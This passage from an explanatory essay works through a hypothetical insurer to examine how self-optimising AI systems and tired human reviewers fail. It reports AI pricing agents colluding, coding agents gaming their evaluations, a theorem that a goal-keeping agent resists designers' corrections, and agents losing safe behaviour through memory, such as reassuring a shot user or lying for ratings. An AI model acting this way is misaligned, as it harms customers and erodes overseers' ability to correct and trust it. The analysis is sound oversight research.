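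In this model, when agents everywhere divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and diversion less attractive. But diversion also makes the common disaster more likely, which lowers *m* and the reward for useful work, while the proxy score keeps its full value. If that effect is strong enough, the economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a great deal. Pinter asked several language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. These answers are weak evidence about real economies.

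The discipline in Pinter's model protects profit, so it protects customers only as far as their welfare affects profit. People who buy bread every week can taste a decline and change bakers. Patients learn how their insurer treats hard cases only when their own case is hard, and by then another insurer may refuse to cover them. The market therefore punishes neglect best when customers buy often, can observe quality and can switch to another seller.

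They also need sellers who compete. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a pricing game in which the competitive price was 1.473 and the monopoly price was 1.925. Agents simply told to maximise profit charged 1.669 on average, about 13 per cent above the competitive price. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents coordinated more steadily when researchers also let a system optimise their prompts for profit.

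*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cautions that high prices alone do not establish collusion, which requires that the agents would punish a rival for undercutting them. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the price increase shrinks quickly with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36 per cent above the competitive benchmark with three patient agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Competition from a different kind of pricing algorithm prevented sustained coordination.

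The law may punish neglect when customers cannot. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation, and that companies answer for it only if they are found legally liable. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, but it can be enforced only if someone detects the deception. Suppose that the insurer saves $1,000 on each valid claim it refuses, and that one refused patient in 20 wins the money back on appeal. The insurer then keeps $19,000 from every 20 wrongful refusals. Neglect stays profitable if the penalty for each appeal the insurer loses is below $19,000, and a system that optimises costs would treat such a penalty as one more expense. If one refused patient in four won an appeal, the necessary penalty would fall to $3,000.

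## Systems that change their own procedures

The insurer's monthly retraining is a mild form of self-optimisation. A company can also let software rearrange the steps of a pipeline, let an agent edit its own notes and tools, or have AI systems help build the model that will replace them. People call all of these "self-improvement", but they differ in what changes, the measure used to decide which changes to keep, and who can still reject a change.

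| What the system does | What changes | What selects the change | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains on new data | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output | Prediction error on recent claims | Engineers, before they install the new model |
| Tunes its workflow | The number and order of steps, and the instructions for each | Score on a set of test cases | Managers, before they adopt the new workflow |
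| Rewrites an agent's memory or tools | Notes on past cases, and small programs the agent wrote or downloaded | Customer ratings or completed tasks | Often nobody, unless someone reviews every entry |
| Helps to build a successor | The next model | Benchmark results and researchers' judgement | The developer's researchers and management, before release |

Engineers who have a month to compare two models can reject the worse one. But an agent that wrote a note after each of the insurer's 12,000 daily claims would make 12,000 changes a day, and reviewing them could take as much work as reviewing the claims. In every row of the table, the measure used to select changes is also only a proxy for good performance, and some coding agents that rewrite their own code have raised their scores by gaming the evaluation.

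### Predictions that change what they predict

Retraining is harder to control than it looks. People choose the rule and the rule stays the same, but the data change, partly because of the pipeline's own decisions.

Suppose 1,000 patients in a rural district have a valid claim each month, and all of them applied when clerks made the decisions. The insurer now forecasts each month's claims from the previous month's, and the pipeline is stricter where the forecast is lower. Patients who receive a refusal, or hear about a neighbour's, stop applying. Suppose also that the number of claims each month is 300, for the patients who apply however the insurer treats them, plus half the forecast.

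| Month | Forecast | Claims received | Forecast error | Valid claimants who do not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 700 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 700 | 650 | 50 | 350 |
| 4 | 650 | 625 | 25 | 375 |
| Eventually | 600 | 600 | 0 | 400 |

The model's reported accuracy rises every month, while the number of patients who have given up almost doubles between the first month and the fourth. The insurer's data do not distinguish these patients from healthy ones, so the forecast of need falls.

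Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical framework for such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if decisions based on it influence the outcome it was meant to predict. The paper describes retraining as *repeated risk minimisation*, in which each new model minimises expected error on the data the previous model brought about. A model is *performatively stable* if it already best predicts the data it brings about, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that a stable model's predictions are calibrated to the outcomes they induce instead of to past data. In the example, the stable forecast is 600, because 300 + ½ × 600 = 600.

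Retraining does not always converge. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), earlier work proved that it does when the model's influence is small and the error function is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. In the example, the model's influence is the factor ½, which halves the distance to 600 every month. If claims were instead 1.2 × the forecast − 200, a forecast of 1,000 would still reproduce itself, but an accidental dip of 10 would grow by a fifth each month and reach almost 800 after two years.

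The same paper proves that retraining can also converge when the model's influence is strong. For this to happen, outcomes must depend partly on something other than the model, as with the 300 loyal applicants, and the engineers must suitably normalise or restrain the model's parameters. A review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes convergence results for several models that retrain at once and for predictions whose errors reduce people's trust in them. It also covers training on data from earlier models, which converges only if the amount of such data is small enough. This condition matters for the insurer because its training data include its own past refusals.

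These results concern prediction, and convergence can leave patients worse off. A forecast of 600 is perfect, and no other forecast could have a smaller error, even after accounting for how forecasts affect applications, but the error doesn't include the 400 missing patients.

#### When a system gains from the loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will exploit such a loop. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system causes in its own inputs. A forecaster can reduce its errors by predicting its patients better, but its errors also fall if hard-to-predict patients leave.

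Krueger and colleagues found in small simulated environments that an outer layer of learning, which adjusts or selects learners according to their results, could lead a system to raise its score by changing its inputs. The insurer would add such a layer if it ran several versions of its model and kept the one with the best figures over a year. That selection could favour a model that drives patients away, even though no engineer would have asked for one.

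The paper's remedy is to swap learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefits from the changes it caused. The insurer could similarly rotate its models among districts. To find the missing patients, though, it would need data from outside the pipeline, such as hospital records of treatments that nobody claimed for. Even paying a random sample of claims regardless of score would reveal errors only among people who still apply.

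### When a rational agent keeps its goal

An agent with access to its own code could also change the goal it pursues. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems would avoid this, because a goal is more likely to be reached if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examined the argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

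In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step and also chooses the *policy*, or rule for selecting actions, that it will use at the next step. Alternatively, it chooses its next utility function, which determines the policy. The utility function gives each step a value *u* between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected value of

*u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

where the discount factor *γ* is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. The sum can never exceed 1/(1 − *γ*). Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a fixed rule for learning from experience is a single policy. The insurer's monthly retraining would therefore not count either, unless the system could rewrite the retraining rule.

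Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to adopt a function that always returns 1. In the paper's example, an agent that is supposed to win chess games finds a bug that lets it do this, after which it has no reason to play well.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent between modifications and may damage itself by accident.
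- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts that its modified self will follow the modified policy.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose badly in some situation that could arise next. Switching to this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the current one, so an agent that always takes the best option will not switch. The same reasoning applies at each later step. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extend this result to agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

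Their theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that they affect neither the environment nor the utility function directly. The agent could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's inputs but not its goal.

Self-modification is harmless here only in the sense that it adds no new error, since the agent keeps its original goal even if that goal is wrong. The paper measures performance by the original utility function and tacitly assumes that this function captures what people want. If it does not, the designers may want to correct it, and a realistic agent will resist. If the insurer used such an agent with the sole goal of lowering costs, the agent would keep that goal through every rewrite of its code and would count an engineer's attempt to add patients' welfare as a loss.

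### How small errors can compound

No real system always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take the same model and let the agent choose an option whose expected value is up to *ε* below the best. They prove that after *t* − 1 steps of self-modification, the agent's expected loss of future value compared with its original policy is at most

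min( *ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*) ).

Because the agent discounts the future, a loss *δ* that starts at step *t* counts today as only *γ*^(*t*−1) × *δ*. An agent that is within *ε* of the best today can therefore accept any later loss for which this product is at most *ε*, and the loss can be larger the further away it is.

With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.01, an agent can achieve at most 100. The bound on the loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and about 1.5 after 500. It reaches 100 after about 917 steps, so by then the agent may have become worthless by its own original standard. With *γ* = 0.9 the maximum is 10, and the bound reaches it after only 66 steps, so an agent that cares less about the future can deteriorate faster. The paper constructs an agent that comes within a factor *γ* of the bound, so a better proof could not lower the bound by much.

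Tětek and colleagues also study perfect optimisers that have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or a discount factor that is slightly too low. Self-modification does not make these errors grow over time, because the agent keeps acting optimally on knowledge that is almost right. But the constant loss can still be large. With *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, an error in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2 out of 100. For an equally small error in the agent's beliefs, the upper bound is 99.5, which is tight to within a factor of two. An insurer's agent with slightly wrong beliefs could therefore do very badly without modifying itself.

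The two theorems are consistent. Both assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, and setting *ε* to zero in the later theorem gives back the earlier one. Everitt and colleagues require a perfect choice, while Tětek and colleagues allow a small error and consider the worst that can follow. Their theorem does not show that a typical agent will deteriorate like this, and they suggest studying models in which large errors are rarer than small ones.

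The later paper also assumes that nobody corrects the agent. If people replaced its policy every 100 steps with one that was again within 0.01 of the best, the bound would reset each time and stay below 0.03. Compounding therefore matters most where people cannot tell a good policy from a bad one or can no longer restore an earlier one.

### Measured loss of safety in agents

Agents built on language models do not fit either theorem closely, since nobody can write down the utility function they maximise. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested such agents before and after self-improvement. They coined the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results, such as the loss of safe behaviour as an agent gets better at its tasks.

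The study describes an agent as a combination of model, memory, tools and workflow. After each task, an update rule changes one or more of these based on what the agent did and the feedback it received. Designers choose the rule to improve performance, and it accounts for safety only if the feedback reflects it. The table shows one or two results for each pathway and the effect of a remedy the researchers tried.

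| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, general 7B version | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of advice and service agents | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools from outside sources, Qwen3-235B | Refusals of infected software | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
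| Workflow for coding tasks | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

#### Model

The researchers examined four models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. With so few requests, chance could account for a drop of this size in a single model. But all four models also declined by 5.7 to 9.4 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 test items. The two versions specialised in coding refused about a third of requests for malicious code before self-training, but only 0.6 and 5.0 per cent afterwards.

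Safety declined even when the problems the models set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. It fell gradually when the team trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten. These comparisons show that the models became less safe after self-training, but not how much of that decline further training on code of any kind would have caused.

SEAgent, a separate agent that operates a computer, also became less safe overall after training on a curriculum it had generated. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, but in tests with "prove you are human" puzzles it fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent.

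#### Memory

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and summarising the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its instructions and its parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 per cent.

A different experiment gave agents in sales, service, medicine and finance a record of past actions and customer feedback. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent reassured them and suggested breathing deeply because similar replies had earned good ratings. Without such a record, none of the tested models gave an unsafe response in these cases.

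The researchers wrote the records for the main version of this test themselves. In the simulated sales conversations, they also instructed the customer to give a high score only to a seller who lied about the product. The experiment therefore shows that agents learn misconduct from feedback that rewards it, but not how often real feedback does so. At the insurer, an agent rated by managers who value low costs could learn from its own notes that refusals earn good ratings.

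Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, the agent's safety stayed stable for more than 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between those points and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

#### Tools

In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar job where carelessness was dangerous. For instance, it wrote a program to unpack archive files and later received an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, agents handled the second job unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used it without the necessary checks.

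The team also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The instructions told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to use the code only for reference. The best of six models refused 7.3 per cent of the 371 samples. When the researchers added an instruction to assess safety first, its refusal rate rose to 69.0 per cent. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the instructions, but the model still did not refuse almost a third of the samples.

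#### Workflow

A program called AFlow improved a workflow for coding problems over 20 rounds, starting from a single step that wrote an answer. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and then combined them into one, but its refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one. In one case it chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. Each step looks harmless by itself, so an engineer who inspected the steps separately would probably have approved the workflow.

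Shao and colleagues hypothesise that the causes are shallow safety training and agents trusting their own experience too readily. Their remedies were mostly short instructions, such as a reminder that memories are for reference only. No remedy restored the figure from before the change in the cases where their table gives one.

### Tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory in Shanghai, repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models, using ten cases for each of the four settings. Ten of the eleven models became less safe with memory. In the service setting, these ten gave unsafe responses in 0 to 10 per cent of cases without memory and in 90 to 100 per cent with it. In the medical setting, their rate rose from zero to between 50 and 100 per cent.

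Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, giving no unsafe response in any setting, with or without memory. Forty cases are too few to show that it is immune, but its result suggests that an agent can use a memory of past successes without copying the misconduct in it. The other ten models gave unsafe responses in 40 to 80 per cent of sales cases before they had memory, so memory explains only part of the later rates of 70 to 100 per cent.

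Reminders to be careful had uneven effects. A reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 per cent to none, but the rate in service stayed at 100 per cent. Two other models did worse in sales when reminded. Before any reminder, all eleven models accepted more than 80 per cent of the infected software projects. A safety reminder lowered this to about 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS stayed at 89 per cent. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction which protects one model will protect another.

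Liu and colleagues also report a case in which self-modification did no harm. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick each of them with 30 web pages containing hidden commands. All four were fooled by fewer pages than before, although for two models the difference was a single page. A third of the network's 100 most popular posts happened to be about safety. Whether an agent changes for better or worse seems to depend on what it takes in, which is encouraging for an insurer whose system gets good feedback but worrying if that feedback rewards refusals.

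Independent checks on each change may work better than reminders. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes safety tools, such as programs that check an agent's planned actions for danger. On average, more than 20 per cent of the tools had security weaknesses when first written. A separate auditing agent then inspected the tools and sent faulty ones back for repair. The share of risky tools fell from 44.8 to 8.2 per cent for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.9 to 1.9 per cent for financial tasks with GPT-4o. Another language model judged which tools were risky, so these figures would not include any weakness that both the auditor and the judge overlooked.

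### AI systems that help to build their successors

Developers of AI models now use the models in their own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models. The figure is too high if those models overrate work by other versions of Claude, and outsiders have no simple way to check whether they do.

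In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The two statements are compatible. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This calculation is simplified, because AI can also speed up the work that people lead, and a task that Claude leads still takes time to run and supervise. But AI systems can take on a large share of the work well before progress doubles in speed.

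How much of the work a model does may matter more for human control than how fast the work goes. Engineers who run an experiment themselves learn things that never reach the final report, such as which results looked odd and which tests they dropped. When a model leads the work, its supervisors learn these things only if they look for them. They can still control the project by redirecting or stopping it, but they may know less about the next model when they decide whether to release it.

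### What a release gate can detect

People still set the outer goal of all these systems and, in most organisations, approve each new version. One could therefore argue that self-optimisation changes little, because reviewers will reject a bad version.

A safety gate can catch many harmful changes. The coding agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent would have failed almost any test of malicious requests. The workflow with the harmless-looking selection step would have failed too, though it might have passed an inspection of its design. Shao and colleagues recommend testing every self-modified component for safety before it goes live, keeping a permanent log of changes and maintaining a tested way to restore an earlier version. They would also require human review of any attempt to change fundamental goals or safety rules.

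A gradual decline is harder to detect than a sudden one. Suppose a model's safe answers on HarmBench fall from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent over 20 releases. The average drop per release is 0.225 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 400 requests. A release check that compares each version only with the previous one would probably pass all 20, but comparing the last version with the original would show 18 more unsafe answers.

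A gate also tests a system at only one moment. The customer service agent that learned to give away refunds would have passed in round 50 and failed in round 60 with no release in between, because its memory changed while its model stayed the same. If the insurer approves a model once a month but lets it write notes after every claim, the system in use will differ somewhat from the one the managers approved by the evening of the same day.

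If the managers tested only forecast accuracy, they would miss the problem in the rural district however often they checked, because each monthly model is more accurate than the last. Returning to an earlier version would not by itself bring back patients who have given up on the insurer. To catch the problem, the managers would have to test for something the pipeline doesn't record. The test also becomes less useful if the pipeline learns from the managers' approvals, because it may then get better at obtaining them.

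An insurer can narrow these gaps by freezing the agent's memory between reviews and comparing every version with a fixed reference, but the agent would perform worse. If a hospital changes its billing codes the day after a review, a frozen agent will make the same mistake for a month, while one that keeps its own notes might correct it by the afternoon.

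## Why people stop checking automated decisions

Freezing a model or comparing it with a fixed reference helps only if somebody reads what the pipeline decides. At the insurer, six reviewers do this, and they can fail even when they are honest, well trained and hardworking. They may not have enough time, and people's attention, judgement and skill can decline when a machine gets nearly everything right.

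### What six reviewers can check

If breaks take up an hour of the eight-hour shift, the six reviewers have an average of 12.6 seconds for each of the day's 12,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim, they could read 252 of them, or 2.1 per cent.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the pipeline's decisions are wrong, or 120 a day, and that a careful reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors in the claims she reviews. A random sample of 252 claims will contain about 2.5 errors, and the reviewers will correct about 1.5 of them. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that to about three.

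Skimming every claim can add more errors than it corrects. If reviewers skimmed all 12,000 claims and caught 5 per cent of the 120 errors, they would correct six a day. If they also overturned 1 per cent of the 11,880 correct decisions, they would add about 119 errors, and the insurer would end the day with almost twice as many as the pipeline had made.

Choosing which claims to review makes a much larger difference than hiring more reviewers. Suppose engineers could identify a group of claims, perhaps large refusals or scores close to a limit, in which 10 per cent of decisions were wrong. In the same 252 readings, reviewers would then see about 25 errors and correct 15. Even if all 120 errors were among the 252 claims, the reviewers would still miss 48.

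Targeted checking needs some sign that a decision may be wrong. A score close to the cutoff signals uncertainty, but a wrong decision can also have a score far from the cutoff, for example when the intake software has swapped the day and month. Warnings can also be unreliable without anyone noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a sepsis-detection model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall accuracy.

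The insurer therefore still needs some random checks, mainly to measure errors. If 52 of the 252 daily readings were chosen at random, that part of the sample would contain about 16 errors a month, and the reviewers would catch nine or ten of them. Those catches would correct few errors, but they would be enough to make a doubling of the error rate fairly easy to notice.

Screening can require less human reading without producing worse results. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast screening trial with almost 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading reduced the readers' workload by 44 per cent compared with standard reading by two people. It also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

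### How attention and skill fail

The figure of 60 per cent depends on the reviewer staying careful all day and all year, and several things can prevent that.

| Effect | What goes wrong | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She accepts the machine's output even though other evidence contradicts it | She reads a doctor's letter that supports the claim and still confirms the refusal |
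| Complacency | She looks less closely because the system has been reliable | She no longer opens the doctors' letters |
| Lapse of vigilance | Her attention drops during long, uneventful monitoring | She opens a letter late in the afternoon and does not take in the date |
| Approval fatigue | Her attention declines as requests for approval pile up | She clicks "confirm" before she has finished reading |
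| Loss of situation awareness | She no longer perceives or understands the state of the system | She does not know that the intake software changed last week |
| Loss of skill | She can no longer do the task unaided | Without a score, she cannot tell whether a claim is valid |

All six produce the same record in the insurer's files, a refusal that a named person has confirmed, but they need different responses. A break helps a tired reviewer but does little for a complacent one, who may be fully awake and have decided that checking is a waste of time. She may be right, given that 99 of 100 decisions are correct and she has 12.6 seconds for each. Lapses of vigilance come from having too little to do, whereas approval fatigue comes from too many requests. A reviewer who is alert, sceptical and skilled can still lack situation awareness because nobody has told her about the new software.

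### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can erode the skills of the people who are supposed to take over when it fails. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to watch the machine, so the operator loses the practice that the routine work used to provide. The remaining failures tend to be unusual, because the designers have already dealt with the ones they expected. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Greater reliability makes this worse, because the operator goes longer between failures and is less prepared when one occurs.

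At ten minutes per claim, each of the insurer's reviewers reads 42 claims a day. If the claims are sampled at random and 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a reviewer comes across a wrong one about every 2.4 working days. If the engineers reduce the error rate to 0.1 per cent, she comes across one about every 24 working days, or nearly five weeks. Few people could keep reading closely if they found nothing wrong for that long.

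Patients are still better off with the improved pipeline, which makes 12 wrong decisions a day instead of 120. Even if the reviewers caught none of the 12, fewer errors would remain than before. Bainbridge's argument doesn't show that automation makes results worse on average. The argument matters most when many failures happen at once. If the pipeline suddenly refuses hundreds of valid claims, the insurer needs people who can recognise a valid claim without a score.

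*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never acquire the skill. An experienced clerk at the insurer learned by deciding thousands of claims herself, whereas someone who joins after the pipeline has taken over learns mainly to confirm its decisions.

The argument depends on people getting their practice only from the automated task, which need not be the case. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*. The argument also depends on how quickly skills fade, which has to be measured.

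### Following wrong advice

The clearest estimate of automation bias that Sánchez cites comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

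The experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, a far higher share of them were wrong than in a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

People can also miss errors when an automated system gives no warning. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast screening readers working alone found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that an AI system had missed, compared with 39 per cent when they worked with the system. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that a reviewer at the insurer might be least careful with claims that carry no warning.

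People may follow wrong advice from a human as readily as from a machine. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent the problem. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training, those who received AI suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

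In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for a more complete kind of deference than automation bias. The Straits Times quotes them as saying that a person who surrenders "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". As the table describes it, a reviewer with automation bias has seen a reason to doubt the refusal but gives that reason too little weight, while one who has surrendered never forms an opinion that could conflict with the machine's decision. Better evidence on her screen would probably help her less, because she isn't weighing evidence.

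People do not always defer to automated systems, and sometimes they would do better if they did. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors evidently did not just copy its answers, but the trial did not establish why they gained so little from it. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

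The difficulty seems to be telling good advice from bad. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor can recheck a marked spot on an image within seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Checking a refusal that comes with a page of fluent reasons is more like checking a diagnosis.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

The studies above tested people while a machine was advising them, but to detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did this with doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres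 introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign colonoscopies to be done with or without AI, so something else, such as a change in season or patients, may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. The drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could not adjust for anything they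 had not recorded.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
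|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase, after the AI was removed, were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside this interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. However, the experienced Norwegian doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their own skills.

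Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish decline could therefore come from a habit of waiting for the marker rather than a lasting loss of ability, and the habit would fade once the doctors stopped using AI.

Even a temporary effect of this kind would be bad for the insurer. Its reviewers check decisions while the pipeline is running, so they are in the same position as the Polish doctors. A habit that would disappear if the insurer switched off the pipeline would still last as long as the pipeline runs.

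### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who work with AI agents now approve very large numbers of machine decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, long asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

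Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before a larger piece of work. They may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted rather than because it is dangerous, but they do read it.

Anthropic also tested attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

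The company had a commercial interest in these results, which it published when it made the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. Those who had reached 50 requests may have clicked through them quickly from the start. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of approval fatigue, though fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the decline.

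Many users no longer approve each action an AI agent takes. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. An earlier Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how this changes with experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

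Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as users steadily gaining trust. It adds that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten.

### When approvals become training data

Inattentive approvals let errors through, and they may also change the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop with four links:

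1. People who oversee an agent for long periods tire. They approve quickly and accept explanations because they read well.
2. Developers treat the approvals as evidence that the agent did well and use them to train or evaluate it.
3. The agent comes to produce what people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are quick to skim.
4. These outputs give people less reason to think, so their next approvals are even less informative.

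This can happen even if no developer intends it. Approval is a proxy for a correct action that someone has properly examined, and the loop begins when people approve actions that are wrong or that they have not properly checked.

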